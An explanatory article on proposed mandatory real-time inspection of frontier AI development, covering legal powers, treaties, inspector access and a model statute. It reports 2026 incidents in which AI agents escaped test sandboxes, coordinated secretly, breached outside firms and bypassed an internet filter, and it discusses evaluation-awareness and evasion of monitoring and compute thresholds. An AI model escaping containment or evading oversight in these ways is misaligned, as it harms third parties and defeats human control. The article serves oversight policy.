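# Mandatory real-time inspection of AI development: legal powers, coordinated national laws and enforcement

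## What real-time inspection of AI development means

Real-time inspection of AI development is a proposed form of regulation in which public officials watch companies and state bodies as they build advanced AI systems, with access that the developer has no right to refuse. In its fullest version, the inspectors answer to an international inspectorate, much as nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors do. They would work on site or through live data feeds from the computers used for training. No such regime exists as of December 2026. Some AI companies let outside experts, known as embedded evaluators, work on their premises, but this access rests on a contract or a voluntary promise, and the company can stop inviting them.

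Much AI regulation attaches to the day a product reaches the public. The case for looking earlier rests on what happens before that day.

### How a developer makes a model

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for any given input. The parameters start out random. In the main training run, a continuous computing job that can last for months, thousands of chips adjust them step by step until the model is good at predicting the next fragment of text or code in an enormous collection of data. Engineers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, along the way. This is the stage that uses very large data centres, and its size is usually measured in compute, the number of arithmetical operations (FLOP) the chips perform.

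After the main training run, a model can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant. Post-training makes it more useful, partly by showing it examples of good answers. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, its attempts are scored, and its parameters are adjusted to favour whatever scored well. For agents, which are models that run programs and use websites on their own, these tasks take place on real or simulated computers, so this is often the first time the model takes actions as well as predicting text. Post-training can add a good deal of capability at a small share of the main run's cost, so the size of the main run is an unreliable guide to what the finished model can do.

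Next, the developer's staff, and sometimes outsiders, test whether the model can break into computer systems or help someone make a weapon, and whether its safeguards hold. They normally do this in a sandbox, a computing environment with no known route to the outside world. The company then usually gives the model to its own staff, who use it to write software and do AI research. This internal deployment may last months. The final stage is release to customers, which some models never reach. The stages don't always follow this order. Engineers also test checkpoints in the middle of a training run, and go back to post-training after release.

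The risks before release change with the stage of development. During the main training run, the most likely harm is theft, since anyone who copies the parameters has the model. During post-training and testing, the model can take actions, and a gap in the sandbox lets it act on other people's machines. During internal deployment, the model gains wide permissions while few outsiders know it exists, and if it helps to build its successor, it may pass on its faults.

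### Four forms of oversight, and when each one looks

Governments can oversee this process through company filings, pre-release tests, periodic audits, or real-time access. These differ mainly in timing. In a hypothetical example, a developer starts a training run in January and moves to post-training in May. During a test in June, an agent escapes its sandbox and gets into another firm's server, and engineers close the gap the same week. Staff use the model from July, an outside laboratory tests it in September, the company releases it in October, and an auditor arrives in December. The table shows what an overseer would learn under each arrangement.

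| Month | At the developer | Filed documents | Test before release | Yearly audit | Real-time access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–April | Main training run | At most, notice that the run exists | Nothing | Records of the run, eight months or more late | Size of the run, security of the parameters |
| May | Post-training | Nothing | Nothing | Whatever records survive | New abilities, if someone tests a checkpoint |
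| June | Agent leaves the sandbox | An incident report, if the company noticed and the law requires one | Nothing | Logs, if the company kept them | The breach, if someone is watching the right logs |
| July–September | Internal deployment | A summary in the company's words | Abilities of the nearly finished model | Staff permissions on paper | Who uses the model, and for what |
| October | Release | The safety report | The test result | Nothing until December | Whether the released model is the one that the laboratory tested |

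Filed documents cost little, and a company can be penalized for a false one, but the company chooses the wording and can report only what it has noticed. Testing a model before release is a much better way to measure what it can do. However, the test comes too late to address anything the model did earlier, and a model that the company never releases may not be tested at all. Auditors can reconstruct much of what happened from logs if someone kept them, but their findings may come too late to help an affected firm, such as one with a broken server.

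Real-time access fills most of the gaps in the table, though all its entries for May and June are conditional. Watching a training run reveals little by itself. The main figure engineers monitor, the loss, measures how badly the model predicts its data, and it can fall just as smoothly whether or not the model is learning to break into computers. To find that out, an inspector on site would still need tests of a checkpoint, but she could have them in May instead of September. She would also need people or software able to read the logs as they come in. Her right to inspect would not include the power to order the developer to stop, which the law would have to grant separately.

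### The incidents of 2026

Events like those in the June row have happened. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI learned only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, investigated the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. As far as METR could tell, their main motive was to understand how the test's scoring program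 worked.

Anthropic also disclosed, on 30 July, that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run bypassed the filter meant to keep it off the internet and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped the run. The Press Trust of India reported the company's account in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

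None of these incidents happened while a customer was using the system, so a check at release would have come at the wrong time. Both July breaches began inside a test, which is also a problem for proposals that rely on more testing. A law that requires evaluations but lets developers decide how to isolate the test environment will create more opportunities for such accidents.

OpenAI's own staff had every log, yet they identified their agents a week after the attack had ended and four days after the victim had gone public. The case for inspectors is therefore not simple, because an inspector looking at the same screens might have done no better, and nobody reads 70,000 messages live. An automatic alarm on traffic leaving the sandbox might have helped, with a copy sent to someone outside the company who had a duty to pass the warning on.

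Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) covers an open letter that called for containment itself to be regulated in response to the incidents. Around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published the letter on 13 October. They argue that voluntary commitments are not enough. They want developers to keep frontier models (the most capable ones) cut off from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, and an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. A few days earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had told Reuters that the EU's existing AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a law can be adequate on paper for companies in Europe without giving anyone access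 to laboratories elsewhere.

### From treaty to company

Inspectors need a chain of legal instruments to enter an AI laboratory, starting with a treaty between states. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which sets out the general rules, a state must perform the treaties it has joined and has no obligations under those it has not. Companies are not parties to these treaties. If Norway and Canada agree that inspectors may enter AI laboratories, Norway owes Canada that access, but a company does not have to admit inspectors until a law of the country where it works requires it to.

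That law, the implementing legislation, gives the inspector power over the company. It has to define which developers the duty covers and what an inspector may enter, see and copy. It also has to give officials of an international body these powers, which they would not otherwise have under national law, and set a penalty for refusal. In some countries a ratified treaty becomes part of domestic law without any further act of parliament, but treaties seldom contain the fines, court orders and rights of appeal that a contested inspection needs.

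If a country has joined the inspection treaty but has not passed a statute to implement it, a company can turn an inspector away without breaking national law. The inspectorate can complain to the government, which is then in breach of the treaty and cannot use the gap in its own legislation as an excuse, but the complaint does not get the inspector inside. A training run lasts months, so it can easily end before the diplomatic dispute is resolved.

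Inspection can work inside one country under a statute alone, just as national inspectors routinely enter factories and banks without any international agreement. But without a treaty, no other government has promised to carry out similar inspections or share its findings, and a developer that wants to avoid inspection can book its next training run in a data centre abroad. Companies will make this argument to a state that considers such a law on its own.

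The chain can also fail in a less visible way. A legislature can require developers by law to contain their models and report accidents, but give no official the right to inspect. The evidence of whether a company has complied then comes from the company itself.

Inspection is harder when a firm has its offices in one country and rents its chips in another. The first country can require the firm to hand over records and can question its staff, but only the second can compel access to the data centre. An inspectorate that wants to follow a training run from start to finish may therefore need compatible laws in both countries, both in force before the run begins.

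### Where governments stand

No link of this chain exists for AI at the international level, though a group of governments has asked for the top link. On 21 September 2026, Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a joint statement at the United Nations. The launch text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), listed leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) counted 21 countries a day later. The leaders ask UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway,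 Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the idea, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the signatories that Stanciuc listed. The statement does not bind its signatories. Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out that it creates no agency, fixes no thresholds and sets up no testing regime.

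It also stops well short of real-time inspection. The leaders ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks, although only a legislature can make a test mandatory. The request to UN members includes the word "verification" but does not specify who would verify what, or when.

The signatories' next step involved AI companies but produced no treaty. On 9 November President Macron of France gathered about fifty participants, some by video link. The meeting produced a declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the September statement and treats verification as urgent. Britain and Japan took part this time, as did the US Treasury secretary and executives of seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas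 para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and build in ways of interrupting them, while governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. The ability to interrupt models is directly relevant to accidents like those of July. But these are promises, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's communiqué contained neither a timetable nor sanctions. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, also said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which is hard to reconcile with matching national laws. Britain intends to raise the subject at the G20, the group of large economies, when it holds the presidency in 2027.

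In the latest UN vote on AI governance, on 25 November, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved Russia's draft resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). By the Russian delegation's account in CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), the dispute was mostly about sharing technology with developing countries and preventing a few firms and states from monopolising it. The draft does not cover military uses. The plenary was due to consider it in December.

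The disagreement that matters more for inspection emerged at the Security Council in September. China called for limits and close cooperation, as CNews also reported, while the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI development and any transfer of responsibility to international organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American companies, and at their sites in the United States an international inspector would have only the powers granted by American law.

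## The legal powers inspectors would need

The law has to give inspectors separate powers to enter buildings, examine chips, records and models, and question staff, because evidence of what a developer is doing is spread across all of these. Permission to enter a data centre does not include permission to read an engineer's messages. If the law only gave inspectors "access" to an AI laboratory, the company could offer them a desk and a weekly briefing and claim to have complied.

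Two groups that want governments to slow or stop the development of more capable AI have worked out such powers in some detail. Both need inspectors to check that nobody cheats. A government that only wanted to know what its laboratories were doing could use most of the same powers.

### Two proposals

In August 2026, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposed Whole-Lab Inspection, under which the United States and China would send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would work beside the staff in offices and data centres, question them and examine the hardware. They would also have read-only access to messages, work logs, code repositories and compute records, so they could not change files or start jobs. They would see roughly what a company's chief information security officer can see.

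The plan relies on monitoring that AI companies already do. They log experiments to track computing time, and according to AI Frontiers most of them also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors would mainly need a login, which would let them find the jobs that use the most compute and check whether these are research into more capable models. They could also see how much compute goes to models working inside the company, and read the training tasks to find out which abilities a round of post-training was meant to improve.

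The other proposal starts by tracking AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than people. Under the draft, any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would have to be in a data centre that the government has declared to the treaty's technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to list their clusters. They would then have to update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips.

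States accept continuous verification at these declared sites. The technical body can use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, meters for power, heat and network traffic, or devices on the chips. It can also require the operator to declare what each job does, and have a job rerun to check the declaration. If the body cannot establish what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off.

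The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is less compute than many 2025 models required. A developer that plans a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP has to report it first and give the technical body supervised access to all the code and data. The run can start only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, have approved it in writing. During the run, the technical body can ask for checkpoints.

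The treaty allows up to 20 challenge inspections of undeclared sites a year in any one country, and the host government has 24 hours to give inspectors access. However, the treaty's executive council must first approve each inspection by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, leaves the decision to a majority of a 15-member council, which removes the veto but is probably harder for either country to accept.

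| What a government might want to know | Whole-Lab Inspection | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Did a big training run at a known site stay within its limit? | Yes, from job logs and compute records | Yes, from the advance report, meters and inspectors on site |
| Did post-training add a forbidden ability? | Probably, from the training tasks and test scores | For runs above 10^22 FLOP; smaller ones need no approval |
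| Is a model doing AI research inside the company? | Probably, from jobs, code and messages | With difficulty; auditors could sit in selected organisations |
| Is there a secret data centre? | Only indirectly, from chip sales, satellite images and electricity use | More likely, from chip registers, monitored chip factories and challenge inspections |

A company could satisfy the chip inspectors while its staff used an existing model to design the next one. Scher and colleagues concede that it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than to check that an old one is not doing dangerous work. A state could also open every office of its well-known laboratories to inspectors while training another model at a site unknown to them. Whole-Lab Inspection is better for finding out what happens inside a known company, and the MIRI draft is better for making sure that the list of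 companies and sites is complete.

### Entry and records

Inspectors on site can count the chips against the register, see who has physical access to them and trace cables to check whether a supposedly isolated test network is isolated. They learn less about the training itself, because a data centre looks much the same whatever it is computing, and the engineers in charge may be in another city. The right of entry therefore has to cover offices as well as data centres, and bind the landlords and cloud companies that own them. At declared sites it should apply at any hour, without notice, for as long as the work lasts.

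Inspectors would need a legal right to stay on site, because otherwise the company decides how long they have. The outside researchers who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face initially had two days on site at OpenAI and eventually had six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A team of six from the evaluation group Apollo Research has since obtained four months there, according to the group's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That is a great improvement, but a training run and the internal deployment after it can last longer.

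Most of what inspectors learn will come from records. Job logs show which program ran, on how many chips, for how long and who started it. The code repository holds the training methods and the history of changes to them. Inspectors can check both against compute records, such as a data centre's power and scheduling data. Suppose the power data show that 10,000 H100s were busy for 30 days, but the job logs account for only 7,000 of them. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, the other 3,000 would have performed about 3 × 10^24 operations. That is three times the limit in the MIRI draft and about as much as it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of its time. The inspector can then ask what those 3,000 chips were running. There may be an innocent explanation, such as work for customers that another system logs.

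Inspectors can seldom tell from logs why people did something, so they also need staff communications. These may show, for example, that an engineer warned that a test environment was leaking and a manager told her to carry on. Companies are reluctant to share such messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale complained that none of the evaluators OpenAI gave access to in November can read the company's internal Slack messages.

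The law should name the types of record inspectors can see and grant live access to them, because a company that prepares a file on request also decides what goes into it. The law should exempt confidential legal advice but cover work messages on private accounts, or staff will move sensitive conversations there. Inspectors also need the right to search with software they choose, since no team can read everything a large company writes. Even with that software, they will miss things. The researchers at OpenAI had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, as Mother Jones reported.

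Reading a log is of little use in a later dispute if the company has since deleted it. AI Frontiers does not mention copies, and the MIRI draft forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of the facility. The ban makes sense because anyone who leaves with a checkpoint has the model, but it would leave the inspector with only her own account to set against the company's files. One solution is to seal a copy on the premises and take away its hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. If anyone alters the copy, its hash will no longer match the inspector's, and nobody can reconstruct the contents from the hash.

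The law would also have to require developers to preserve records before anyone suspects them of wrongdoing, because the evidence usually dates from before the suspicion arises. It would have to specify which logs and messages to keep and for how long. Checkpoints of a large model take up so much storage that keeping one at set intervals would be more reasonable than keeping them all. Without this requirement, an inspector who hears in June about something that happened in April may find that the records are gone.

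### Interviews and protection for staff

Employees can tell an inspector which of thousands of logs matter and describe things that were never written down. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR's proposed method for investigating incidents therefore combines transcripts of what the AI did with staff interviews and a study of the training conditions.

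Inspectors learn much less from interviews if the employer chooses the witnesses. At OpenAI, Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve the company before the conversation becomes substantial, although Boise State Public Radio also quotes OpenAI's reply that evaluators may ask to speak to others. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces a further condition that Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Even so, evidence is hardest to use when it comes from an employee who knows about a problem that left no documents.

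A statute should let the inspector choose whom to interview, including contractors and former staff, and keep managers out of the room. Interviewees should be able to bring a lawyer or colleague of their choice. The MIRI draft is weak here because it allows the researcher's home state to oversee the interview, supposedly to prevent misconduct by the foreign inspectors. A researcher who knows about a secret state project would then have to reveal it in front of her own government.

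People will also keep quiet if they could lose their jobs for talking. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account and says that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. A company can describe any unwelcome disclosure as a breach of confidentiality unless the law states that disclosures to inspectors are not breaches.

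The MIRI draft already contains much of the protection that whistleblowers would need. It voids confidentiality agreements that would prevent a report, and it forbids dismissal, blacklisting, prosecution and the cancellation of visas. The visa rule matters to foreign researchers whose right to stay depends on their jobs. The draft also protects relatives and obliges states to offer asylum. A national law would also need a rule on the burden of proof. Employees can rarely prove why they were dismissed, so an employer that dismisses someone soon after she has spoken to an inspector should have to show that it had another reason.

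### Tests and monitoring equipment

Records show how a developer trained a model, but inspectors have to test it to find out what it can do. A test just before release comes too late to prevent accidents like those of July, so inspectors need the power to test training checkpoints and models the developer never intends to sell.

Without the power to test models themselves, inspectors depend on scores from the developer's own tests. To use that power, they need chips to run the model on, engineers who can explain how to operate it, and a version without the filters that block dangerous requests, since the filters hide what the model can do. They should not have to reveal their questions beforehand. They must also follow containment rules, because an inspector's test can go wrong just as a company's can. Under the MIRI draft, officials test models at the technical body's facilities or in monitored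 data centres, and other governments may get a summary of the results but not the model.

Apollo Research reports that its earlier work with OpenAI showed that a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour. A good test result may therefore mean only that the model recognised the test, so inspectors should compare it with logs of the model's ordinary use.

Monitoring equipment gives inspectors a record that the company did not write. A sealed power meter shows that chips are working when the logs show them idle, and a device on the network can raise an alarm when traffic leaves a sandbox. Scher and colleagues also hope to use such equipment to tell training from ordinary use, because training with 2025 methods needs much more traffic between chips. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish, since the model spends much of the time attempting tasks, and the meter readings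 probably look a lot like those from answering customers.

Without monitoring devices, inspectors would have real-time access only while on site and would have to trust the company's logs the rest of the time. The law has to let inspectors install, seal and service these devices, and make tampering an offence in itself. It should also limit what the devices record, because one that copied customers' conversations would collect far more than an inspector needs.

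### Which developers the duty covers

Proposals would limit inspection to some of the firms that train models. Most set the limit by the amount of compute used in training, because chips are easy to count and larger runs tend to produce more capable models. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed treaty thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. They also found disagreement over whether to count only the main training run or also post-training and the compute used to run the finished model.

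Whether the law works depends on how that dispute is settled. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP for any single run, a developer could use 9 × 10^25 for the main run and 2 × 10^25 for each of five rounds of reinforcement learning without crossing it. The total would be 1.9 × 10^26, almost twice the threshold. Another developer could download a strong model that someone else trained and published, and do only the post-training, so its own count would leave out the compute used to train the original. Both may end up with a model as capable as one that the law covers.

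The MIRI draft deals with part of this by defining post-training as a training run and banning it above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for the main run. But it does not add successive runs together. It also leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. By the draft's own assumptions, a cluster of that size performs 10^22 operations in 7.3 days, so it could illegally exceed the 10^23 limit after 73 days without any inspector or meter detecting it.

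Rules that apply only to training would not cover internal deployment, because a company that uses a finished model changes no parameters. Its staff could have a thousand copies work on designing a successor without adding any operations to the training count. Yet Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise at this stage, for example if a model tampers with its successor.

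A threshold based on spending would be harder to evade by splitting up training runs, since the money appears in the accounts however the company labels the work. But it would also catch firms that spend heavily on chips only to serve customers, and miss a small team that post-trains a published model cheaply. State laboratories may not have accounts that outsiders can trust. A threshold based on capability would be closest to what people worry about, but nobody can reliably predict capability before training, and inspectors who could enter only after a model had proved dangerous would be too late to inspect its development.

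A workable definition would therefore cover developers rather than individual training runs. It would count all the compute that a company and its affiliates use in a year for training, post-training and internal deployment, and let a regulator designate smaller developers whose models do alarmingly well in tests. Inspectors could then examine all of a covered developer's AI development, however small the job. The compute threshold would need regular revision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would achieve in two years what takes 9 × 10^24 now.

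### Whether inspectors may stop the work

Whole-Lab Inspection gives inspectors read-only access, which implies that they watch and governments act on what they find. But in the AI Frontiers article, inspectors would also limit how long agents may work unattended, prevent models from starting training runs and block the deployment of a model that has become too capable. Read-only access does not allow inspectors to do any of this. Someone would have to give the company orders, and the article does not make clear who.

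There are good reasons not to give inspectors the power to halt a run. An American inspector in Shenzhen or a Chinese inspector in San Francisco would have an obvious commercial motive to find something wrong. Mistakes would also be expensive. If chips rent for $2 an hour, a cluster of 100,000 costs $4.8 million for each day it stands idle. The evidence is often weak as well. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British AI Security Institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They report that it is also hard to show that a system is dangerous, since a model that answers biology questions well can't necessarily help a novice build a weapon. Engineers may also talk less openly to someone who can shut down their project.

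Those who want inspectors to have the power are mainly worried about delay. The July attack lasted three days, and it would have been over before an inspector's report could pass through the inspectorate, a ministry and perhaps a court to produce an order. The report might also be ignored. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on actual decisions. Scholefield and colleagues want to give a network of national AI safety institutes the authority to pause development when the risks are unacceptable.

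The MIRI draft is stricter. Its technical body can pause a run, or a whole class of runs, over "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors" and decides when work may resume. Such a vague test makes sense only if the developer has to prove that its model is safe, because a regulator that had to prove danger could not stop work on weak evidence. Much of the disagreement about halting is about who bears this burden of proof, and a legislature should settle that openly instead of leaving it to the inspector on duty.

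The two sides also have different emergencies in mind. An inspector can observe that an agent has left its sandbox or that someone has unplugged a monitoring device. In those cases a pause of two or three days is a small burden, especially since engineers can usually resume a training run from the last checkpoint. Deciding whether a model has become too capable requires judgement, so it is usually worth taking a few more days for a regulator to hear the company. This suggests letting inspectors order a short emergency stop and leaving anything longer to a national authority. Even this power would have been useless in July unless someone had noticed the attack while it was happening.

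### A model clause

The following text for a national statute combines these powers. A schedule would set the amounts and periods that will need frequent revision.

Inspectors would need a law that covers any person or public body that, together with its affiliates, has used more than a set amount of compute in the past twelve months to train, post-train or internally deploy AI models. The regulator could also designate a developer if a test showed that one of its models had a capability listed in the law. Inspectors accredited by the regulator could enter and remain at any place where a covered developer, or a supplier of compute to it, carries on AI development, at any hour and without notice. They could read job logs, code, compute records and work communications as they arise, except confidential legal advice; seal a copy on the premises and take away its hash; interview present and former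 workers without the employer; test any model or checkpoint, using compute and technical help from the developer; and install and seal monitoring equipment. The developer would have to preserve specified records and checkpoints for a set period. An inspector could order it to suspend a training run, test or internal deployment for up to 72 hours if she reasonably believed that a model was acting outside its authorised environment or that someone had obstructed the inspection, and only the regulator or a court could extend the order. Nobody could penalise a worker for informing an inspector, and a contract term forbidding it would be void. An employer that dismissed or disadvantaged the worker within two years would have to prove that it had another reason. Inspectors could use what they learned only to establish and report whether the developer had met its legal duties. The developer could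 ask them to withhold a secret but could not alter their findings.

In subsection (1), the word "affiliates" prevents a company from dividing its compute among subsidiaries to avoid inspection. Including internal deployment keeps a firm under inspection after it has finished training and is using its model mainly to do research. It also means that some large companies will come under the duty because their staff use AI heavily for ordinary office work. The regulator would need a power to exempt these companies, which the schedule could contain.

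Under subsection (2), a company must admit an employee of an international body once the government has accredited them. A government that wants to protect its industry can therefore obstruct inspections by accrediting slowly or refusing every capable candidate. To prevent this, the treaty should set a deadline after which accreditation is automatic unless the government gives a reason.

Subsection (3) lets the inspector test a checkpoint where it is, but gives her no right to remove the model or copy its parameters off the premises. Paragraph (d) will cause arguments about how much compute is enough. A fixed share of the developer's capacity might be easier to enforce than a promise of reasonable help.

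The 72 hours in subsection (5) are a guess, long enough for a regulator to meet over a weekend. A suspension does not allow anyone to delete the model, which is then the main piece of evidence. If an agent has already copied itself to another company's server, an order to the developer is not enough, and the regulator would need a separate power over the server's owner.

Subsection (7) addresses an ongoing dispute over who controls what embedded evaluators publish. In September, more than 100 researchers and others called for evaluators to have full editorial control, in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what these evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions,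 and OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. Subsection (7) gives inspectors control over their findings but lets the company object to the disclosure of a particular secret. Someone other than the company must then rule on the objection, ideally while the report is still useful.

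## What access AI companies give today, by choice and by law

At present, the outsiders with the widest access to an AI company's work are six employees of METR, the organisation that investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. They work inside Anthropic with the company's permission and have no legal right to that access. Officials have no legal power to watch a model being built. The European Commission, for example, can fine a developer that withholds a document, but it cannot send anyone into the developer's laboratory to look for it.

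### The pledges of September 2026

Until this autumn, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models from outside the laboratories. Brundage and colleagues (2026) wrote in January that outsiders had no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security were accurate. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that evaluators should work inside the laboratories, and his company committed to hosting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI matched the pledge the same day and promised evaluators "employee-like access". It is unclear how much access that means, because an engineer on a training run can open files that a colleague in sales cannot.

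The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, responded within a week. Its open letter of 18 September asked for control over what its members publish. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that evaluators also wanted access to the same systems, data, tools and offices as a company's internal assessors, a direct line to the board, and protection from retaliation. Without a line to the board, an evaluator who found that managers had overruled a safety team would have to report it to those managers. The letter also asked each company to give access to several groups with different specialities, and to avoid evaluators with whom it had other significant business.

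Some of the signatories stood to get the work, so the letter was partly a bid for it. But more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed it, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Three days later, GovAI, a research institute, came to similar conclusions. Its *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessments would cover how a company monitors the agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models behave as intended. GovAI also asked for a clear way to escalate urgent findings between reports.

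At the end of September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It provides for internal and external auditors to assess the companies' safety measures (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and gives officials no right to inspect anything.

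### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced its terms with METR in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models' neural networks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

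These are good terms by the standard of the open letter, and in one respect they go beyond formal access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended. But the ban on sharing architecture details leaves a real gap. A new design could, for example, move a model's reasoning out of readable text, and METR would need to know about the design to explain why monitoring had become harder. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners in large banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot dismiss its examiners.

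Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, and so far only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, has this access to review one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge.

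How to fund evaluators and keep them independent is harder to settle. METR accepts access and free use of models but no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*. Anthropic pays Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide. That is hard to reconcile with the forum's condition about other business. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists proposes that companies and governments pool the money for evaluations, which Anthropic also supports. A pool would make more difference to Faculty's independence than to METR's, since METR already charges nothing and would still need companies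 to invite it in.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Depending on the evaluation, they can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. The terms that thezvi quotes give each organisation a separate task:

- Apollo Research is to check whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
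- METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors missed.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of the tests that OpenAI uses after post-training, and cannot publish results about models that stay inside the company.
- Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

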